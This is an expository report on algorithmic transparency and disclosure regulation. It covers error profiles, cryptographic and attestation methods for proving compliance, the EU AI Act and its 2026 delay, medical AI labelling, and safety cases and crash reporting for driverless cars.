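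*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how an employer can benefit from publishing its hiring model, even when applicants game it. Suppose the model favours applicants who have taken a programming course, which makes them better at the job, and applicants who play chess, which does not but is more common among talented people. While the model is secret, talented applicants already stand out through chess and have little reason to take the course. Once the employer publishes the model, everyone takes up chess, so talented applicants have to take the course to stand out. If the course is much easier for them than for others, only they will take it, and the employer can identify them more reliably than before. If it is only slightly easier, everyone may take it. The employer can then no longer tell the applicants apart, but it may still gain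 because they are all better at the job.

This is a mathematical model with no data, so it cannot show how often employers would benefit. In most cases where the firm prefers transparency, applicants would be better off with secrecy, because openness makes them spend more effort competing for the same jobs. The result still refutes the claim that publishing a model must make its predictions worse.

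### Copying

A company has less reason to spend years improving a model if rivals can take the result for free. This argument against full disclosure is strongest for model weights, since a rival with them could run the same model almost immediately. Cofone and Strandburg accept that an accurate commercial system may need some protection.

They find the argument much weaker elsewhere. A government agency that builds its own system has no competitors, and the public has already paid for the work. When an agency commissions a system, the contract can cover the cost of development. If a system makes many mistakes, little in it is worth copying, and disclosure might help someone build a better one.

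Trade secrets do not usually last forever, because competitors can take a product apart or invent the same thing themselves. Neither is easy with a lender's model, because the lender keeps the model in-house and trained it on records that nobody else has. The secrecy can therefore last much longer than the lender needs to recover its investment. Patents and copyright can protect some parts of a system while letting the public see them.

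### Attack

Security is the best reason not to publish the weights of a safety-critical system. An attacker who has them can calculate which inputs will make the system fail, such as small changes to a road sign that cause a driverless car to misread it. Cryptographers can publish their algorithms because security depends on a secret key, which users can replace if it leaks. A neural network has no such key, so if its weights leak, the provider has to train a new model or accept the risk.

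But hiding a weakness does not remove it. Björkegren and colleagues warn that "security through obscurity" exposes systems to substantial risk. Attackers without the weights can still search for failures by trial and error, or develop attacks on a similar open model. Secrecy gives the provider time, which helps only if somebody uses it to find and fix the weaknesses. The danger of attack is therefore a reason both to keep the weights from the public and to let inspectors examine them in a secure room. A detailed list of known failures could also help attackers, so a regulator might wait to publish one until the provider has fixed the failures.

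### Secrecy that protects the decision-maker

Cofone and Strandburg's main concern is that decision-makers can use these arguments to hide careless or self-serving design. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf but has different interests and better information. Here the agent is a lender, employer or public body, and the principal is the public, which wants fair and accurate decisions but cannot see how the agent makes them.

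PredPol, a program for predicting crime, made predictions that were wrong more than 99% of the time. A police department that bought the program would complain about missed crimes but had little reason to complain about false alarms. Similarly, an employer with plenty of good applicants loses little by wrongly rejecting some of them, while the rejected applicants may lose a great deal.

Cofone and Strandburg would therefore require decision-makers to disclose an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake and how the mistakes are distributed across groups. Suppose the invented lender assesses 1,500 people from each of two groups, and in each group 1,000 would repay a loan and 500 would not. The lender estimates its errors by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays.

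| Group | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 225 of 1,500 (15%) |
| B | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 145 of 500 (29%) | 225 of 1,500 (15%) |

If the lender published only its overall error rate, it would appear to treat the groups equally. The full profile shows that the lender refuses 120 more creditworthy people in group A than in group B. Publishing these figures would not help anyone cheat or copy the model.

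Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, such a gap would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. The regulator would assume that the public needs to know more unless the lender could justify the gap. Disclosure might then proceed in stages:

1. The lender publishes its error profile, the share of each group it approves, the sources of its data and what the model predicts.
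2. The regulator asks the lender to explain the gap. The lender replies that it had few past borrowers from group A, and supplies statistics about its training data.
3. If the explanation is unconvincing, an independent auditor examines the weights and the relevant code under a confidentiality agreement.
4. The auditor finds that the model treats student loans like credit card debts, although people with student loans usually repay the lender. The regulator publishes this finding and orders a correction, but the weights stay secret.

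The profile also helps to test the lender's excuses for secrecy. If a lender wrongly approves 29% of the people in group B who would not repay, it cannot easily claim that it needs secrecy to stop undeserving applicants from getting loans. The claim is more plausible for group A, where the lender makes few such mistakes, but disclosure there could also help many people who were wrongly refused.

A gap in error rates does not prove that a lender designed its system badly. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 that if two groups repay at different rates and an imperfect score's approvals are equally reliable for both, at least one of its error rates must differ between them. The invented lender cannot use this defence because two thirds of each group would repay, but real lenders often could, which is a good reason to make the presumption rebuttable. Regulators would also have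 to check the figures, since the lender calculates its own error profile.

The proposal suits loan decisions better than braking systems. Cofone and Strandburg see less need to scrutinise the design of a system that rarely makes mistakes, but a braking system that fails once in 100,000 stops could still kill many people.

### Proving compliance without publishing the system

Even if a regulator has approved a formula, an applicant cannot tell whether the lender used it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes cryptographic methods for checking this without publishing the formula.

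With a sealed commitment, the lender combines its formula with a long random number and runs both through a function that produces a short code called a hash. It publishes the hash before any applications arrive. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, and the random number prevents outsiders from finding the formula by hashing likely guesses. If a dispute arises, the lender shows a court the formula and the random number, and the court recalculates the hash. A match proves that the lender had settled on this formula in advance, but not that the formula is fair or that the lender used it for a particular applicant.

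A zero-knowledge proof can fill the last gap. The lender turns the calculation into a set of equations and answers mathematical checks that a false result would almost certainly fail, while the secret values stay masked. An applicant could verify, without learning the weights, that the sealed formula leads to a refusal for an income of 30 and a debt of 14. But the proof establishes only that the lender followed its formula. It would be just as valid if the applicant really owed 9 and a clerk had typed 14, or if the lender wrongly refused 20% of one group and 8% of another.

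Bicakci (2026) writes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that these proofs are practical for small formulas but still far too slow for large language models. Bicakci instead proposes remote attestation for public agencies that use language models to help score grant applications. The model runs in a protected part of a computer chip, which even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor then checks that the signature is genuine, that the hash matches the approved version and that the signed report is not a copy of an old one. A signed record links each application to the model, the scoring rules and the result, so the agency cannot secretly change a score afterwards.

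Remote attestation might have revealed that New York's DNA laboratory rewrote its program after validating it, because the new version would have had a different hash. It would not have revealed the Alcotest's memory error, which was part of the approved code. Bicakci acknowledges that attestation cannot show whether an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct. Auditors must also trust the chip's manufacturer. These methods can make an audit more useful by proving that the audited system is the one in use, but they cannot replace an audit.

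### Tiered disclosure in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts tiered disclosure into law. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products.

| Audience | What the Act provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight (Article 13) | No right to code or weights |
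| Authorities | Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) and data sets (Article 74) | Authorities must keep secrets confidential (Article 78) |
| Authorities that need more | Source code (Article 74) | Only if they need it and other checks are not enough |
| The public | A database of systems for most listed uses (Articles 49 and 71) | Police and border systems are in a non-public section |
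| Affected people | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Only for significant decisions in most listed uses |

The technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results. It must also state what the system is designed to optimise, which for the American health score was the accuracy of its cost predictions.

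The instructions for deployers must, when appropriate, describe how well the system performs for particular groups. For many listed uses, providers must upload these instructions to the public database, so outsiders may get something close to an error profile. But providers have considerable freedom to decide when such a description is appropriate. Cofone and Strandburg would make group performance figures compulsory.

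Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, authorities that want source code must make a reasoned request and show that they need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Testing, auditing and checks of the provider's data and documents must also have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". An authority can therefore demand the code without running every possible test if it can explain why further tests would be insufficient.

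This order is sensible for most investigations, since testing usually takes less work than reading code and finds more errors. But an authority may not know that its tests are insufficient until it has seen the code, as the Alcotest case showed. Cofone and Strandburg would require a company with a suspicious error profile to justify its secrecy, whereas Article 74 of the Act requires the authority to justify its need to see the code.

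Article 74's rule on code does not mention model weights, which matter more than code in a learned system. Annex VII does give notified bodies, which assess some products before sale, access to trained models and their parameters. Its condition is stricter than Article 74's because other reasonable means must have been both exhausted and found insufficient.

Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, so companies have much less commercial reason to refuse them access. But the public may never learn what an inspection found. Article 86 entitles affected people to a narrower explanation than the Lords' "full and satisfactory explanation". A bank might comply by saying that an AI score counted heavily and that high debt was the main reason it refused credit, without explaining how the model calculated the score. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled separately on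 how to balance such explanations against a credit scorer's trade secrets.

### The 2026 delay

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws, a year later than planned.

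Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary of the amendment, notes that duties for general-purpose models and bans on certain practices continue to apply despite the delay. The stated reasons for the delay do not mention public registration or Article 86, which are in other parts of the Act. But both depend on the rules that define high-risk systems, which are postponed, so a refused borrower may struggle to use Article 86 before December 2027.

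The amendment also makes lasting changes. Providers that decide their system is not high-risk, even though its use is listed, must still register it, but with less information. New York's hiring law had no such requirement. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documentation, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, becomes the supervisor of many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, appoint outside experts and order providers to explain their systems, but it must still meet Article 74's conditions before it sees source code.

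The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Companies would have had to spend money complying without knowing what would count as compliance. This is a fair argument for delaying duties that depend on standards, such as proving that a system is robust enough. It is less convincing for delaying disclosure, because a provider does not need a European standard to write down what its system predicts or how often it is wrong.

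The European Commission's own *AI Act* overview gives a reason not to wait. It warns that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect, and that existing laws are insufficient. People who apply for jobs or loans will have to rely on those laws for another 16 months.

Some will wait longer, because a provider that puts one unit of a system on the market before the new deadline can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A provider could release a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and sell it to private lenders for years. If the provider later found a serious flaw, it would have a reason not to fix it, because redesigning the system could bring all the postponed duties into force.

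## What must medical AI disclose?

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for AI in medical devices until August 2028. But Europe, Britain and the United States already regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. These laws mostly require makers to inform regulators. A mix of narrower rules covers disclosure to hospitals, doctors and patients, and the United States exempts some software from device regulation if doctors can check its advice for themselves.

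### Advice that a doctor can check

Congress created the American exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It covers some clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes most of the statutory test. To qualify, software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors;
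- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- aim to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that meets all four conditions as "non-device" and regulates the rest (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A program that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition even if it explains its answers well. The last condition matters for software that uses patient records, as the pneumonia models did.

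*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how FDA interprets the exemption. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that makers state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. That list does not include source code or model weights.

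Suppose one program recommends an antibiotic, lists the symptoms and allergies it took into account, and links to the guideline it applied. A doctor can check each step. Another program uses a neural network and estimates the same patient's risk of death at 23%. Even if its maker supplied everything on FDA's list, the doctor would not know why the estimate was 23% rather than 10%. The statute concerns the basis for a recommendation, so the neural network should probably not qualify. But the items on the list describe the software in general, and a maker could argue that supplying them is enough.

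The 2026 FDA guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version in one respect. Hooper Lundy reports that FDA will not enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. This is sensible, since adding inappropriate options would not help a doctor.

FDA has also changed how it treats urgent decisions. The 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions because, in FDA's view, it did more than support a professional's judgement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA now considers urgency under the last condition, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the advice. National Law Review adds that FDA will consider how automated the software is. The new reasoning fits the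 maze experiments, in which people checked an AI's answer when checking was easy. But Covington notes that FDA still has not defined "time-critical", so the maker of a sepsis alarm, for instance, has to guess how many minutes a doctor needs for that review.

A more basic weakness of the exemption is that it depends on whether a doctor could review the advice, and the evidence that doctors do this well is poor. In the CORA trial, many doctors gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA could ask makers to measure how often doctors catch the software's mistakes, which would test the assumption behind the exemption.

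Exempt software needs no FDA review before sale, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that the new guidance lets more products be sold without review. Developers of these products therefore explain them to doctors instead of submitting evidence to the FDA. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, because the statute mentions only health professionals. Covington notes that the guidance does not address such tools.

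### A label in the health record

Under a separate American rule, doctors receive information about predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified systems.

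Under the HTI-1 rule, developers of health record systems had until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists many of these attributes, including who developed and funded the tool, when the developer last revised it, what it outputs, its intended use and the uses it is unsuitable for. Developers must also describe the training and test data, provide information on validation and measured performance, and disclose whether the tool uses certain demographic, social or health data. Doctors must be able to reach a plain-language version of this information from the record system.

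The American health score that understated how ill Black patients were predicted cost, which an accurate entry for its output would have revealed. The entry on demographic data could have misled hospitals, however, because the score did not use race. Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, and a list of inputs could have alerted doctors to this. But the performance entry would presumably have contained Epic's own favourable results, not the much worse ones from Michigan.

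The rule also has a large gap. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the rule applies to tools that a developer supplies as part of a certified system. A hospital that builds its own model, or buys one elsewhere, may have no label to show its doctors. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

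ONC now wants to "fully remove" the requirements for the labels, which it calls "model cards". Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* sets out a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise another seven, with the model card change among the revisions. The changes cannot take effect without a final rule.

ONC's general argument is that the criteria it proposes to cut are well established in products already on sale, duplicate other requirements or hinder innovation. Duplication is a weak reason to remove the labels from exempt decision support, which FDA does not review. If the health department adopts the proposal, a predictive tool could reach a hospital with no FDA review and no compulsory label. A large hospital could demand the same information in its contract with the supplier, but a small clinic has much less bargaining power.

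### What the public can find out

The FDA had authorised nearly 700 AI-enabled devices when Shick, Webber and colleagues described its work on transparency in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). The agency publishes a summary of the evidence for many of the devices it authorises, and these summaries differ by route to market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This does not always require a new clinical trial.

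In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) point out that hospitals, researchers and patient advocates have few regulatory documents they can routinely consult other than these summaries. Earlier audits found gaps in what the summaries report about the demographics of the patients studied, model development and clinical validation. The gaps in demographics and validation are more serious for a hospital, which needs to know whether a device works on patients like its own.

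Lui and Wang also suggest, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that a summary can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail and still give readers little help in assessing a device. This is plausible, since a hospital could not learn from a page about a network's layers how many cancers the network misses in older women.

European products have done no better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) used a survey to score how much information makers of medical AI had made public. Products without a peer-reviewed publication scored between 6.4% and 11.8%, and products with one scored between 22.7% and 60.9%. The paper argues that journal publication is no substitute for a legal duty to disclose, because makers can choose whether to publish. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a maker with a low score may still have given its regulator all the information.

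### Two European laws for one device

EU medical device law sorts products into classes by risk, from Class I to Class III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in Class IIa or above, so a notified body must examine it before sale. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats AI in such a device as high-risk because the device requires this examination. Both laws therefore apply, but the maker can combine the paperwork in one technical file, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during its ordinary device assessment.

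The notified body could therefore see nearly everything, including the trained model if necessary, and the hospital would get the Act's instructions for deployers. Patients get much less, because the Act's public database and its right to an explanation cover only the uses it lists, which include credit scoring and emergency triage but not medical devices in general. Under the Act, a patient whose scan an AI has misread will therefore generally have no right to an explanation, while a borrower will have one, even though only the patient's case is safety-critical.

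*The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) found that EU device law required public summaries of safety and performance only for implantable and Class III devices, which excludes most medical AI. The EU's device database showed whether a product was software, but not whether it used AI. An older patient could not look up how well a given device worked for people their age.

Device makers complain that the overlap makes them prove similar things twice. Experts at a conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act whose detailed requirements would apply to them only through device law. This could spare makers some duplicated work, but it would reduce disclosure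 unless device law included the AI Act's requirements on training data and instructions for hospitals.

### Britain's commission

In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, led by doctors. A year later, after hearing from more than 12,000 people, the commission made 44 recommendations. According to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a summary by the health technology news site HTN, a weakness in the current rules is that makers of many AI products declare them to be Class I themselves, so the products may be used without anyone outside the company having assessed them.

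Several of the recommendations concern what people should be told:

- **Patients:** health organisations should take a "proportionate, system-level approach" to transparency about the use of AI in care.
- **The public:** anyone should be able to search for safety information about a specific device, including adverse incidents.
- **Hospitals and regulators:** they should be able to identify which AI devices are in use, and which version of each.
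- **Clinicians:** the people who use a device should get clearer information about it and about safety concerns.

Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, gives the wording of the recommendations on patients and model versions. The recommendation on versions addresses a known problem, since many healthcare organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model long after its replacement came out. A doctor who reads that a model performs well needs to know whether their hospital uses the same version.

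The recommendation on patients is vaguer. Patients told the commission that they wanted to know when AI was part of their care, but a "system-level" approach might mean a notice on a hospital's website that few of them would see. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that in the commission's earlier call for evidence, patients wanted clarity about the role of AI, while professionals wanted explanations to be proportionate. Explaining every piece of software in a ten-minute appointment would leave a doctor little time for the patient, but a line in the patient's letter could say that an AI had read the scan, which would take no appointment time.

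The commission also proposed continuous monitoring of devices in use and "L-plates" for new models, which would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if they performed well. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes workshops in which 78 members of the public discussed how to regulate medical AI. Accuracy was their top priority, and they considered human oversight a critical condition. The group was small, but its members had several sessions to think about the subject, so their views are more informative than a quick poll.

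The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance alone does not require manufacturers to disclose anything. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by the end of December on changes to AI devices, and to consult next year on which products count as devices and how to classify them. The MHRA is also starting to test ways to monitor AI devices after hospitals begin using them.

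### Design or performance?

| Duty or proposal | Who receives the information | Information about design | Information about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's exemption for decision support | Clinicians | Inputs and how the maker developed the software | How the maker validated it |
| US health-records rule | Clinicians | Output, intended use and training data | The maker's test results |
| FDA's public summaries | Anyone | Often incomplete | Often incomplete |
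| EU AI Act, from 2028 | Notified bodies | Technical file, and the trained model if necessary | Test results |
| EU AI Act, from 2028 | Hospitals | Purpose and limitations | Accuracy and known risks |
| UK commission's proposals | Patients and the public | Whether their care involves AI | Safety information and adverse incidents |

Only the EU's notified bodies would get close to full technical transparency. The other duties require disclosure of selected facts about a system's design and some evidence of how well it works.

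The case for disclosing evidence of performance has better support. Tests against patients' outcomes showed that Epic's first sepsis model was weak, and later that its less readable replacement was better.

Some facts about design are still worth demanding because they help testers decide what to check. In the pneumonia project, for example, a hospital that knew the training records came from treated patients could have asked who had received unusually aggressive care. The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents doctors who work with much of this software, asks for transparency about training data, robust evidence for every use, and a review by the regulator whenever a maker significantly updates a model. Those requests are better supported than a demand for source code, which few hospitals have the staff to examine.

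Most performance evidence, though, comes from makers and describes a product before hospitals start using it. Haris Shuaib, whose company monitors AI in British hospitals, told the MHRA that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Shuaib's company would profit from compulsory monitoring, but the sepsis studies support this claim.

### Reviewing an AI's prescriptions

A regulator could also control a medical AI almost entirely by checking its outputs, and the British commission's L-plates could work this way. Suppose a regulator let an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI could choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and oversight would loosen in stages:

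1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

A reviewing physician can judge whether a cream suits a patient without seeing the model's code or weights. By the rule of three, if physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.6%. If the AI made a serious error once in every 1,000 cases, there would still be a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding none in the first 500.

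That may be good enough for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but it would not be for a drug such as insulin, where one wrong dose can kill. The short list of treatments is therefore an important part of the safeguard, because it limits the damage from errors that the reviews miss.

The calculation also assumes that physicians catch every error in the prescriptions they review. A physician who sees only the information the AI collected may not discover that a patient forgot to mention an allergy, and one who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less carefully. The regulator could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and counting how many the physicians stop. After any significant change to the model, the reviews should start again from the first patient.

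## What must be shown about automated vehicles, aircraft and weapons?

A regulator can limit a medical AI to acne creams at first, so that its early mistakes will seldom do lasting harm. A driverless car has no equally safe place to start, because it could kill someone on its first public journey. Regulators therefore need good evidence before such a machine enters service, and honest reports of what it does afterwards.

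### The safety case for a driverless car

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a maker must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and that its test environments, including any simulations, are credible. The maker must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring its cars once they are on the road. Each car must record safety-related data.

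Governments voted on identical texts under two treaties, as CTV News reported. Under the 1958 treaty, a maker that gets approval in one member country can sell the same car in the others without further checks. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members of this treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the rules will take effect around the end of January 2027. The United States, Canada and China are not in the 1958 treaty and voted under one from 1998, which leaves each country to put the rules into its own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that a country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

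According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, the most important document a maker must produce is the safety case. Suppose a maker claims that its robotaxi will stop for anyone standing in the road on a rainy night. The safety case might support this with three smaller claims:

- the car never exceeds 30 miles per hour on rainy nights;
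- its sensors detect a person at least 25 metres away in heavy rain;
- it starts braking within 0.3 seconds, and loses 5 metres per second of speed every second on a wet road.

The argument that connects them is a formula:

Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, the car needs 4 + 18 = 22 metres to stop, which leaves 3 metres to spare. At 40 miles per hour it would need about 37 metres and hit the person. The speed limit is part of the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. The draft requires makers to describe these conditions.

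An assessor can follow this argument without the code or the weights, but has to ask how the maker arrived at the figure of 25 metres. If the maker tested only with people in light clothing, or used simulated rain that affects the sensors less than real rain does, the evidence does not support the claim. The assessor should also look for missing claims. This safety case, for example, does not cover someone who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead.

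A safety case describes one version of a car, but makers update their software often. The draft therefore also requires a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding hazards and acting on them, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor might check who can block a software release and whether anyone has done so.

The draft sets no numerical pass mark and requires no particular technology, so makers can still use neural networks that nobody can fully explain. Its benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that this comparison is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent assesses them.

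That danger is greatest in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Texas with the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the data behind Tesla's certification. NHTSA is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its judgment that some safety standards did not apply. In the European Union, an authority would have had to approve the car before sale.

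An authority can approve a system without showing the public the evidence. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request. Tesla may have had real secrets to protect, but a regulator could black those out and publish its reasons for believing the system is safe.

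### Recording and reporting crashes

Under the UN draft, investigators must be able to retrieve a car's recorded data in a standard format, and the maker must help them interpret it. A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 94 metres in the 7 seconds before the event. The images could show that a pedestrian was in plain view, but not why the network missed her. To study that, investigators would need to replay the sensor data through the same version of the software.

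The United States has required crash reports since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines, which depend on whether the system drives by itself or assists a driver who must stay attentive.

| Type of crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Five days | Five days |
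| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000, with none of the above | Monthly | No report |

The five days start when the company learns of the crash. A company must report if its system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Failing to report fully or truthfully can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

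NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. In October 2025 two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Popa reports that Tesla confirmed in its filings that driver assistance was engaged, but blacked out all three items. Under the order, "engaged" can include a failed attempt to switch the system on in the 30 seconds before the crash. Readers of the public reports therefore cannot tell whether the system stopped the cars.

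In a second submission, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. This is persuasive, because an account of how a car came to a stop would seldom help a competitor or an attacker, and a company could redact any sensitive technical details.

Consumer Reports also criticised the rule that a company has to report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators contacted it a month later. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate its driver assistance, but had not designed the programme to send crash data.

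NHTSA kept the order unchanged in May 2026 but plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it replied that "notice" of a crash already covers information from any source. That does not address companies that arrange not to receive such information.

NHTSA also declined to require mileage figures, saying the reports are meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can ask for mileage when it investigates, but the public cannot tell from the reports whether ten crashes happened over one million miles or one hundred million. NHTSA also rejected independent verification, because it would delay the first report. Avoiding that delay makes sense for a report due in five days, but it is a poor reason to leave later updates unchecked.

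### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to the US Department of Justice, it did not detect that she was underneath and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees, including some who briefed officials the next day, knew about the dragging before those meetings, according to the outside law firm's findings that Cruise released. The staff intended to play a video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reports that connection problems stopped the video from playing in some meetings. Two of Cruise's written reports under the crash order also left out the dragging, which NHTSA discovered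 only by watching video it had requested.

California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the law firm Quinn Emanuel said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. But later in 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

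One honest sentence from Cruise would have been enough to tell regulators that its car had dragged someone, and they did not need source code to learn it. Technical evidence became useful afterwards, when engineers had to find out why the car had moved again. The system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it would normally pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. A safety-case assessor could have raised this hazard earlier by asking how the car checks that nobody is underneath it before it moves.

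Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false or misleading safety information. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. A company can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Because withholding information is an offence, a company could not rely on officials to notice the crucial seconds of a video.

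The threat of prison might also make engineers reluctant to talk after an accident. The Act partly addresses this by creating separate inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. Aviation investigators have worked this way for decades. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well criminal penalties and no-blame investigations will work together.

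### How aviation traces its software

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites American guidance that sets aviation a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing cannot confirm that an aircraft meets this target, so regulators also examine how engineers built it. For software, most makers follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA. It requires more of software whose failure would be more dangerous.

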